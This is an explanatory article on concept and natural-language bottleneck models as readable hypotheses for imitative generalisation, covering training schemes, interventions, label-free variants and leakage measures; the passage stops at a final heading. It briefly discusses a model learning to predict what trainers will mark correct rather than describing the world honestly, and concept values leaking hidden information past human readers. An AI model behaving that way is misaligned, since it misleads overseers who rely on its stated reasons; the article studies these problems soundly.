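# Concept and Natural-Language Bottleneck Models as Partial Bridges between Readable and Trainable Representations

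## Why a hypothesis should be readable to people and easy to train

A bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that passes every prediction through an intermediate form that a person can read. In a concept bottleneck model, this form is a list of named properties, such as "has a fluffy coat" or "has pointed ears", each with a value. In a text bottleneck, it is text that the model writes about the input. Another part of the model then predicts the answer from the list or text alone. Bottleneck models are part of interpretability, the field that tries to make trained models understandable to people. They are also relevant to imitative generalisation, an AI safety proposal that requires an object that people can read and a computer can improve by training. Whether such an object exists for hard tasks is an open question.

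The proposal addresses a problem that arises, for example, in classifying dog photos. Suppose someone trains software to identify breeds using labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow. The software must then label new photos, in which some huskies stand on grass. Two hypotheses fit the training photos equally well: that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf, or that a photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. They disagree only on the new photos, where the white-pixel hypothesis misses the huskies on grass. A systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

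Both hypotheses fit the training photos equally well, so in ordinary machine learning, which one the network learns depends on its tendency to learn some hypotheses more readily than others, loosely called its prior. People have a prior too. Someone who has never heard of huskies still expects a breed name to refer to the animal and not to the ground under it. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that there is no particular reason to believe the prior implicit in neural networks is a good one. It is hard to say what this prior favours, even for current language models. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is about which of several equally well-fitting policies a model learns by default.

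Barnes worries about questions whose answers nobody can check, not about errors like mislabelling a husky, which do little harm. Developers can train a model only on questions they can answer, but they would also like to use it on questions they can't answer. A model that has learned to predict what its trainers will mark as correct fits the training data at least as well as a model that honestly describes the world, and it fits better where the trainers have made mistakes, because it reproduces them.

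### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, proposed replacing the network's prior with a human one, and called the idea learning the prior. Barnes restated it as imitative generalisation. In her version of the dog example, the labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no reference books. The labelled photos contain the knowledge they lack, but in a realistic case there would be too many photos for anyone to study. So a computer studies them and records what it finds in the hypothesis, z, which here is a guidebook for naming breeds. The computer searches among all the guidebooks it can write. One might describe huskies by their coats, and another by the snow around them.

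Each candidate receives a score with two parts. People read the guidebook, without looking at how well it works, and estimate how plausible it is. This is the prior judgment, Prior(z). They also take the guidebook on trust and use it on the training photos. For a photo x with the correct label y, P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person following the guidebook gives to y, and the product of these probabilities over all the photos is the likelihood. The search looks for the z that maximises

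log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photos. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule without its constant, and the winner is the hypothesis that a person ought to find most probable after seeing all the data. Barnes adds that z should not be a single best guess about the world. It should itself express uncertainty, as a guidebook does when it gives a range for a dog's height.

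Suppose, for illustration, that people find the coat guidebook a hundred times as plausible as the snow guidebook, which is a lead of 4.6 in natural logarithms. Both guidebooks lead people to the same labels on the training photos, so the two sums are equal and the coat guidebook scores higher. But the prior enters the score once, while the sum has a term for every photo. With a thousand photos, the snow guidebook would score higher if it raised the probability of the correct label by a factor of only 1.005 per photo on average. The human prior therefore decides between hypotheses that fit almost equally well, but a sensible hypothesis that fits noticeably worse will still score lower. This will matter for models whose readable form reduces their accuracy.

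People can't review every candidate guidebook and every photo, so trained models stand in for them during the search. One model imitates people's prior judgments, and another imitates the labels people would give using a given guidebook. As the search moves on to new guidebooks, people supply fresh judgments so that the models never have to work far from their training data. When the search ends, people use the winning guidebook to label a random sample of the new photos, which have grass in them. A final network learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest.

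This procedure avoids relying on machine learning to generalise across the distribution shift. The final network learns from a random sample of the same photos it will label, and neural networks are dependable in that situation. People handle the change from snow to grass, since they have read that a husky looks like a wolf and can recognise one on a lawn. Anyone who doubts a label can have a person check it. The procedure guarantees only average quality, because a network that fails on one photo in a million may well show no failure in the sample.

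In imitative generalisation, a guidebook's likelihood depends only on the predictions that people make with it. The seemingly simpler method of asking a model for a prediction with its reasons, and penalising reasons that sound wrong, does not force the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the prediction.

### Using a hypothesis and judging it

People thus have two jobs that are easy to confuse. They use z by accepting it and applying it to one photo at a time, and they judge z by asking whether it is a reasonable account of dogs. The snow guidebook is very easy to use, but people can also easily see that it is a poor account of dogs and reject it.

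A harder case is a hypothesis Barnes describes on AXRP, which is to copy whatever a big neural network outputs. People can use it easily, and it gets the training photos right. But it gives them nothing to judge, and trusting it on the new photos means trusting the network's prior again, which the scheme was meant to avoid. For the scheme to work, people would have to give this hypothesis a low prior. Barnes also asks that, if someone could extract structure from the network and show it to a person, the hypothesis that shows this structure should beat the one that relies on the black box. She thinks this may be achievable but finds it unclear how to represent hypotheses so that it happens. The size of z adds another difficulty. People may be able to put a probability on a single sentence of a guidebook, but Irving points out in *Learning the smooth prior* that no one has a good method for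 combining such estimates into a score for the whole.

### Three demands, and two forms that fall short

The hypothesis z must be able to represent whatever a neural network could have learned from the same data, and it must be roughly as easy to optimise as a network. Otherwise, people using z will predict worse than the network, and developers will have a reason to use the network instead. People must also be able to understand z. An ordinary network meets the first two requirements but not the third. Barnes called meeting all three the core hard problem of the proposal, and said in 2021 that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work.

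A long text is the obvious candidate, but its first weakness is that it has no gradient. When a computer trains a neural network, it calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and it makes millions of these changes at once. A word cannot change by a small amount, so a search over texts has to try whole alternatives. Barnes suggested that people could demonstrate how to revise a guidebook and that a model could learn to imitate their revisions.

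Language models have since made this kind of search practical for short texts. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes a method that improves a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before any request. An optimiser model sees examples, the responses to them and the rewards those responses earned, then proposes a better prompt. This process repeats, keeping the prompts that perform best. The paper calls this "legible learning" because the system learns by changing readable instructions while its weights stay the same. The optimised prompts can still contain distracting and unhelpful instructions that make them harder to read, and the abstract published by MATS, a research and education programme, mentions a method for removing these. The missing gradient is therefore less of an obstacle than it looked in 2021, at least where a page or so of instructions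 is enough.

It is much less clear that text can carry perceptual knowledge. Most people who can recognise a husky would struggle to write down how they do it, and a few photos would teach a beginner faster than any description. A blind labeller with only the guidebook and the raw pixel values would need the guidebook to explain how to calculate edges from pixels, shapes from edges, and so on up to ears and tails. Vision is at least something people are good at, whereas Barnes's own example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She says that writing out everything it has learned would be hopelessly inefficient and that the reader would have no idea what was going on. Irving also does not regard a "wall of text" as a realistic form for z, and would prefer a network that produces statements on request.

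The other candidate is a neural network annotated with short notes that describe what its parts detect. The computer adjusts the weights and notes together, so that the combination looks plausible to people and helps them predict correctly. The perceptual knowledge can stay in the weights, and the blind labeller can consult an ear detector and a fur detector instead of a long text about edges. As Barnes describes it, a person would check which detectors the husky detector draws on. Its structure makes sense if it uses detectors for fur, pointed ears and a tail, but the person should be suspicious if it uses only a snow detector.

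All this depends on the notes being true. Barnes expects them to be true because false notes would spoil people's predictions. For example, if the part labelled as a detector of pointed ears in fact detects boats, people who rely on the label will get the dogs wrong. The argument works for boats but is weak for snow, the case the scheme was meant to handle, because snow and huskies always appear together in the training photos. If a part that detects snow has a note that reads "wolf-like dog", people who rely on the note will still get every training husky right, so the error does not lower the likelihood. Only the prior judgment could catch the error, and a person who reads a plausible note on a detector whose insides are unreadable has little evidence to judge it by.

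### Bottleneck models as a compromise

Bottleneck models combine features of readable and trainable representations. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived a design that researchers had used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, and adapted it to modern networks. An encoder, usually a large neural network, turns a photo into values for a short list of concepts, which people chose and put into words. A head, often a simple linear formula, turns those values into the answer. Ordinary gradient training can shape the encoder, which holds the perceptual knowledge. Someone who reads the head can see that a fluffy coat and pointed ears count towards "husky", and can object if "snowy ground" does.

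Koh and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand and correct a model's predictions. They imagine a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model. She may want to know whether the model judged the joint space to be too narrow. Or she may notice that what the model counted as a bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray, correct that one value and let the model recompute the grade. Treating such a model as a candidate for z applies their results to a question they did not set out to answer, and the results fit that question imperfectly.

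In imitative generalisation, a person makes the prediction by reading the words of z in their ordinary sense, whereas in a bottleneck model a trained head makes it from numbers. If the value named "fluffy coat" also rises slightly whenever there is snow, the head can exploit that rise, but a person judging by coats gains nothing from it. Bottleneck models therefore lack the test that was supposed to keep z true to its plain meaning, which is that people get the right answers by reading it that way. The encoder is also as opaque as any other network, so the name on a value can be false, just as a note on a detector can.

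### Measuring what a value carries

Information theory has a measure for what a value carries beyond its name, and a coin is enough to explain it.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An unseen toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty resolved by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a bent coin landed heads nine times in ten, the entropy would be only about 0.47 bits, because "heads" would usually be a correct guess. In general, entropy is the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p.

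Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and writes "heads" or "tails" on a card, but writes the wrong word one time in ten. Reading the card reduces the entropy of the toss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If the friend chose the word at random, it would carry none.

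Conditional mutual information is the same reduction in uncertainty for someone who already knows some third thing. Suppose the friend uses blue ink when the word is right and black ink when it is wrong. The colour alone has zero mutual information with the toss, because blue is just as likely after heads as after tails. But someone who has read the word can use the colour to work out the toss. This removes the remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which is the conditional mutual information between the colour and the toss, given the word.

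Someone who reads the cards for their plain meaning gets 0.53 bits from each. A machine trained on cards paired with the true results will learn the ink habit and get the full bit. In a bottleneck model, the breed corresponds to the toss, the plain meaning of "fluffy coat" to the word, and the ink to whatever else the encoder's score for "fluffy coat" varies with, such as snow.

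## How concept bottleneck models work and which parts a person can read

Koh and colleagues write the encoder as a function g and the head as a function f. For an input x, such as a photo, g(x) is a list of k numbers, one for each concept, and the model's prediction is f(g(x)).

To build a concept bottleneck model, a developer can take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. Each training example needs a photo, the correct answer and the correct value of each concept, which people have to supply. After training, the model needs only the photo.

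### A husky score and a correction

Suppose a model has three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a linear head with these invented weights:

husky score = 2 × fluffy coat + 1 × pointed ears + 3 × wolf-like face − 3.5.

A score above zero means the dog is more likely than not to be a husky. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

A husky is lying on a lawn with its face in shadow. The encoder returns 0.9 for the coat, 0.8 for the ears and only 0.2 for the face. The score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 3.5 = −0.3, which gives a probability of 43%, so the model gets the breed wrong. A person sees from the photo that the face is wolf-like and replaces 0.2 with 1. The head recomputes the score as 1.8 + 0.8 + 3 − 3.5 = 2.1, and the probability rises to 89%.

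Replacing a value in this way is called an intervention. The person in the example can intervene without having heard of huskies. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be useful in cases like this, where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. Most people, for example, can identify the colour of a bird's wing more easily than its species.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, so the model's response is not evidence about causes in the world. For example, a model can use swelling as a sign of arthritis, so correcting the value for swelling can improve the model's arthritis grade even though swelling does not cause arthritis. Similarly, a weight of 3 on "wolf-like face" means only that the face is a good clue to the class.

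### Which loss reaches which part

Training uses two measures of error. The concept loss measures the gap between the encoder's values and the labels people gave, and the task loss measures the gap between the head's answer and the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes that differ in which parts of the model each loss can change.

In independent training, the concept loss adjusts the encoder and the task loss adjusts the head. The head learns from people's concept labels and receives the encoder's outputs only when the finished model is in use. In sequential training, the developer trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the head on the encoder's outputs, so the task loss still adjusts only the head.

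Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. Here the gradient of the task loss runs back through the head into the encoder, so the task can reshape the concept values. For the bird experiment described below, λ was 0.01. At that setting, a change to the encoder that makes the concept loss worse by 1 still pays if it improves the task loss by more than 0.01. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network with names written on some of its units. With a very large λ, it behaves like a sequentially trained model.

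The training method affects whether a concept bottleneck model's concept values carry extra information that the label predictor can use. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, so it never learns to use extra information in the concept predictor's outputs. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first and the label predictor learns from its outputs, so it can learn to use any extra information they contain. In joint training, the concept predictor is also rewarded when the final label is correct, which can lead it to encode extra information in the concept values. Soft concepts, passed on as probabilities or scores, leave more room for this than hard concepts, passed on as 0 or 1.

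### Results on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three schemes on two tasks. The first used 36,369 X-ray observations of knees from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The model graded the disease from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second task was to identify the species in 11,788 bird photos covering 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same kind without the concept loss.

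| Model | Error in knee grade | Error in bird species | Error in knee concepts | Error in bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, in grades for the answer and in standard deviations for the concepts. An ordinary network has no concept values, so the researchers trained a linear formula, called a probe, to estimate the concepts from the network's internal activity. Most bird attributes are absent from most birds, so a low error rate is easier to achieve than it looks. The F1 score accounts for this by combining the share of detected attributes that are actually present with the share of present attributes that the model detects. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models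 and 0.77 for the probe.

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the ordinary network was more accurate. The gap was widest for the two training schemes that don't use the task loss to train the encoder, and joint training closed most of it. The joint model's concept error was also slightly lower, so some of the gain may have come from better estimates of the attributes. But concept error doesn't measure whether the predicted values also carried extra information about the species.

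The human labels also did not ensure that each value represented the concept it was named after. Individual bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings, including young birds that look different and birds whose wings were out of sight. An encoder trained on such labels learns whether a bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings. In the knee data, radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who showed definite arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers set the missing values to zero for everyone else. Zero is a sensible guess, but it makes the label for "bone spurs" depend partly on the grade it is supposed to help predict.

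### What interventions showed

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concept values with the labels in the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy improved substantially after several corrections. The bird results are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because a real expert would sometimes be wrong and birds of one species do not all look alike.

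The independent models gained most from corrections. Their heads had been trained on human labels, which are what a correction supplies. On the knee task, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but more accurate once all ten concept values were correct. The joint bird model did not benefit from corrections. The researchers suspected that the cause was partly technical, since its head took unbounded scores as input, so they had to pick a somewhat arbitrary score to represent "yes". When they gave the head probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

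In a knee model trained jointly with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The model had learned values that worked better for its head than the true ones did, yet a radiologist would have taken the concept names at face value. Interventions can therefore test whether concept names are accurate, as well as correct predictions.

A person cannot read the head of the knee models as a list of weights, because it was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. With a linear head instead, the knee models were about as accurate before any intervention but gained less from corrections, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The bird models had a linear head with 112 weights for each of the 200 species, or 22,400 in all.

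### Names and scores without human labels

Labelling every concept in every training photo is expensive, so since 2022 developers have increasingly used other models to do it. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, cut them into short phrases and selected phrases that were distinctive and varied. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scored how well each phrase fitted each photo, and a linear head learned to classify photos from these scores. With all the training data, this method averaged 85.7% accuracy across eleven datasets, against 87.4% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained a new layer on top of an existing network to reproduce CLIP's scores. One of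 the prompts they gave GPT-3 was for the things most commonly seen around each class, which for a husky could easily produce "snow". More recent work automates the choice of concepts further. The pipeline in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated about 26 concepts per class for a set of everyday images and kept about 17 after automatic filtering. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts with a pool of features that a network has found without labels, and repeatedly adds to the bottleneck the feature that best accounts for its current mistakes.

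In these models, the name is attached to a score that nobody has checked. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such scores with expert labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* and found that their quality varies widely. On the bird photos, an object detector that takes text queries reached a precision of 0.97 (few false reports) and a recall of 0.90 (few omissions). On computer-drawn pictures of simple coloured objects, CLIP reached only about 0.3 on both. A model can give good answers even when its concept scores are poor. In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if these drawn pictures contained a red pill. The label-free design achieved an F1 score of 0.96 on the answer but only 0.57 on the concepts, while a model trained on human labels scored 0.99 on both.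 When the researchers used expert labels for only 340 of the 48,000 training pictures to guide the concept scores, the concept F1 rose to 0.91. A small number of expert labels may therefore provide much of the benefit of human checking, at least for concepts as simple as shape and colour.

### Names, head and encoder

A person can read the concept names in a concept bottleneck model, and the head if it is linear and not too large, but cannot read the encoder.

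Concept names are easy to read but may have little to do with the predictions. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in designs such as the label-free one, where each concept value is a weighted sum of an existing network's features and the head is a weighted sum of the concept values. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, a head with enough concepts can undo the first step and recover whatever combination of features best separates the classes, regardless of the names. With random strings of letters or terms from Roman law in place of the concepts, such models still classified photos from 100 categories with more than 85% accuracy. The names mattered more when the encoder's final step was non-linear. Random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, but it was still around 60%, compared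 with 1% for guessing.

A person can read the head's explanation of a single prediction, which lists how much each concept contributed. For the husky on the lawn, after the correction, the face contributed 3, the coat 1.8 and the ears 0.8. A person can also read the weights, which hold the hypothesis behind all predictions. If each concept is either present or absent, the weights in the example amount to a rule that a husky has a wolf-like face together with a fluffy coat or pointed ears. People can judge whether that rule describes huskies well, and might object that it would miss any husky photographed from behind.

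Suppose the head had a fourth concept, "snowy ground", with a weight of 2. Its value is 0 on the lawn, so it contributes nothing and the explanation of that photo stays the same. But the rule has changed, because any fluffy dog with pointed ears now counts as a husky when it stands on snow, whatever its face looks like. A reader could learn this from the weights, but not from any number of explanations of lawn photos. A prior judgment is about the hypothesis, so it has to start from the weights.

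Oikarinen and colleagues offer both kinds of reading for a model that sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images. Its weights connect "citrus fruit" to both oranges and lemons and use colours to tell the two apart, much as a person would expect. The head has 34,550 non-zero weights, but each class uses only about 35 of them, so a person can check one class in a few minutes, though checking them all would take a long time. The researchers improved the model by editing ten weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation photos but made 17 others wrong. They recommend testing every such edit on data, because its side effects are hard to foresee even when a person knows what the weight connects.

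Errors elsewhere in the model were harder to deal with. Some classes lacked a suitable concept, such as two species of snake whose patterns are hard to describe. Adding concepts means retraining, and a side channel that carries unnamed information to the head would make the model less readable. Other errors came from the encoder. In one photo of a kitchen strainer, the value for "a hat" was high, and the model predicted a kind of bonnet. Setting that value to zero corrected the answer for that photo but did not repair the encoder, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as "mostly a black box", so a similar photo could cause the same mistake.

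The husky rule depends on its encoder in the same way. The rule operates on three numbers, so it describes dogs only if each number measures the concept it is named after.

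## Leakage: information in concept values beyond the concept

A concept value can match its label on every photo and still carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose half the dogs in a collection wear a collar and half are huskies, and the two facts are as independent as two tosses of a fair coin. Knowing whether a dog wears a collar is then no help in telling its breed. A model has one concept, "wears a collar", and its encoder gives these values:

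| Dog | Value for "wears a collar" |
|---|---|
| Husky with a collar | 0.9 |
| Other dog with a collar | 0.7 |
| Husky without a collar | 0.3 |
| Other dog without a collar | 0.1 |

The collar concept is 100% accurate, because every dog with a collar has a value above 0.5 and every dog without one has a value below 0.5. But the four values all differ, so a head that has learned the pattern can predict the breed every time. The mutual information between the collar C and the breed Y, I(C; Y), is 0 bits, while I(value; Y) is 1 bit, which is all the information in Y. The extra bit is leakage, meaning information in the bottleneck that the stated concept does not account for. Measuring concept accuracy does not detect it. Text can also leak information through word choice.

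A person who reads 0.7 will take it to mean the model is fairly sure about the collar. Rounding the value to 1 removes the information about the breed, so no head can do better than guessing.

A linear head can't use all of this information from the collar value alone, because it can only set a threshold. The values for huskies (0.3 and 0.9) alternate with those for other dogs (0.1 and 0.7), so the best threshold gets three of the four rows right. Now suppose every collar has a name tag, and the model also has an accurate value of 0 or 1 for "has a name tag". Subtracting 0.6 times the name-tag value from the collar value leaves 0.3 for every husky and 0.1 for every other dog. A linear head can therefore separate huskies from other dogs perfectly, with a positive weight on collars and a negative weight on name tags. A person who read those weights would conclude that huskies tend to wear collars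 without name tags, although no dog in the collection does.

### Predictions from irrelevant concepts

Real encoders can leak in this way even when nothing in their training rewards it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a concept bottleneck model with only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but left out every four and five and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones.

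The researchers trained the model sequentially, so the encoder had already finished training when a head learned to predict odd or even from the encoder's probabilities. On new images, the head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain this leakage by how an encoder produces a probability, which depends on an image's distance from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Images on the same side of the boundary can lie at very different distances from it, and those distances reflect general differences between the images. The researchers calculated the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which they vary most. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the value for "is a four" and −0.67 with the value for "is a five". An image's position along this direction was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the head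 was using the two values as rough coordinates of the image. The value for "is a four" could hardly measure resemblance to a four, because the encoder had never seen one.

Leakage limits what people can learn from a head that predicts well. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if a model's value for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, it doesn't follow that tremors and the disease are associated in the data.

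Their second experiment used joint training and an incomplete list of concepts. They generated data from three independent numbers, x, y and z. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were. One bottleneck model had concept values for x and y only. A network given the true labels for these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. That is the most the two concepts allow, because when exactly one of x and y is positive, the answer depends on z. The bottleneck model reached 0.999. Its values for x and y also contained information about z, and each alone predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75.

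Adding a third, unnamed value that was free to represent the missing information (z) did not solve the problem. The value did not consistently represent z across training runs, and it sometimes contained information about x and y. Even a model with all three named concepts mixed them to some extent, since each value predicted the other concepts with an AUC above 0.6. The heads also gave x more importance than it has in the true rule, so people who read them would have misjudged how the task works.

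Making the concept values uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either. Concept whitening trains a network so that the parts representing different concepts are uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict any of three concepts about digits from any of these parts. One reason is that correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square completely.

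### Why hard concepts can leak too

A hard concept is either 0 or 1, so it cannot represent the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. However, a combination of many hard concepts can carry a lot of information, even if no single concept means anything.

Ten random straight lines can divide a map into up to 56 patches. Which side of a single line a town lies on reveals little, but the ten answers together identify its patch, and someone who knows which patches are mountainous can then guess the town's altitude quite well. Mahinpei and colleagues tested random concepts that similarly divide the space of possible images in two without regard to meaning. A modest number of them, even as hard concepts, captured more about the images than one might expect. They note that this happens when the data vary in only a few independent ways, as handwritten digits do, because a few cuts are then enough to locate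 an image. The models that Tapli and colleagues built on random strings of letters show how well a head can perform with meaningless names.

By contrast, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats a hard, independently trained model as free of leakage by definition. The two papers partly concern different things. In the map example, every answer is true, so no value contains more information than its label does. But it would still be wrong to infer from accurate predictions that they depended on what the concepts mean.

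### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept value carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, two concept values carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) attributes the same distinction to Makonnen and colleagues (2025).

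Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's value for it, y the answer and H the entropy. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the extra information as a share of all the uncertainty about the answer. For the collar it is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible score. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the corresponding comparison for a pair of concepts:

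ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both scores are then averaged over a model's concepts. The two kinds of leakage often occur together, and the collar example shows why. Suppose a second concept, "is lying down", is independent of both collar and breed, but its value follows the same pattern of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Each value has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two share 1 bit only because both contain the answer, the breed. The interconcept score is therefore 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5.

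A more direct measure is the conditional mutual information I(ĉ; y | c), which is what the model's value adds for someone who already knows the true concept. The rules of information theory connect it to the concept-task score:

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ).

The left side is the difference that the concept-task score uses. The right side is the leaked information minus the information about the true concept that the encoder has lost. An encoder can therefore leak a lot of information and still score zero if it loses an equal amount. Suppose a dog is a husky exactly when it has both a fluffy coat and a wolf-like face, and each trait occurs independently with probability one half. If the value named "fluffy coat" tracks the face instead, it is as informative about the breed as the coat is, so its score is 0. The conditional measure gives 0.5 bits. Concept accuracy would also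 reveal the error, because the value would match the coat only half the time. The concept-task score is therefore informative only alongside concept accuracy.

Concept accuracy alone is not sufficient either. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn pictures of three-dimensional shapes, and both were right on every concept and every answer. The only difference in training was λ, the weight of the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the first model did as well as a head trained on true values, but the second was 67 percentage points less accurate than that head. The two leakage scores also differed between the models.

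Across eight test settings, the correlation between a model's concept-task score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The correlation was usually weaker for the interconcept score. The shortfall is a one-sided test because a model that gets worse when given the true concepts has leakage, but one that doesn't get worse may have it too.

The scores also have limitations. Concept values are usually continuous, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information from samples, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes. The scores also look at concepts only singly or in pairs, and a larger group can carry information that no single value or pair reveals. Suppose a model has ten concepts that name the same thing, such as "collar", "neck strap" and "band around the neck", each with a hard value. On every dog that is not a husky, all ten values are correct. On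 huskies, whose thick fur hides the collar, exactly one of the ten is wrong, and which one varies at random. Half the dogs are huskies, so each concept is 95% accurate. No single value reveals anything about the breed, and any two values agree slightly less often than they should, so both scores are exactly zero. Yet the ten values together reveal the breed, because they disagree on every husky and on no other dog.

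### Where a low score can mislead

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared four designs on pictures of fictional robots, which belong to one of two types depending on their body parts. Because the researchers wrote the rule and drew the robots themselves, they knew every true concept value. The four designs were:

- the standard concept bottleneck model;
- the concept embedding model (CEM), in which the head receives a vector of numbers for each concept instead of a single value;
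- the probabilistic model (ProbCBM), which represents each concept as a spread of possible vectors;
- the energy-based model (ECBM), which learns to detect concepts and predict the answer from one shared encoding of the image.

The researchers measured both leakage scores in one training run of each design. In a separate test over ten runs, they intervened on some of the robots by replacing the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding does not change any concept from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing information beyond the concepts. The last column gives the change in accuracy on those robots, in percentage points.

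| Model | Concept-task score | Interconcept score | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has the best score of the four, near zero. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that this is because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information. It uses the concepts only when someone intervenes, and its accuracy then drops. A person who read its concept list would learn something about the robot but very little about why the model gave its answer.

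By contrast, the standard model's concept values contained some extra information, but rounding them did not make its predictions worse. Its head was trained on true concept labels of 0 and 1, so it never learned to use anything else. A leakage score thus measures the extra information in the values, and a separate test has to establish whether the prediction depends on it.

Measured leakage also depends on which part of the model researchers examine. A concept embedding model calculates a probability for each concept, but its prediction head uses the concept vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept training removed leakage from the probabilities, while the vectors came to hold more information about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would therefore have missed the leakage in the vectors.

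Skirzyński and colleagues ran the rounding test on the label-free design with three sets of automatically chosen or labelled concepts. Substituting the model's own rounded answers lowered its accuracy by 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points, and substituting the true labels lowered it by 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points. The losses are so similar that most of the damage must come from removing the in-between values, not from the corrections themselves. The pattern was similar on photos of 25 bird species, though in a single training run. Correcting every concept, which forces a model to rely on what its concepts mean, lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% but raised that of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%.

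### What makes a model leak

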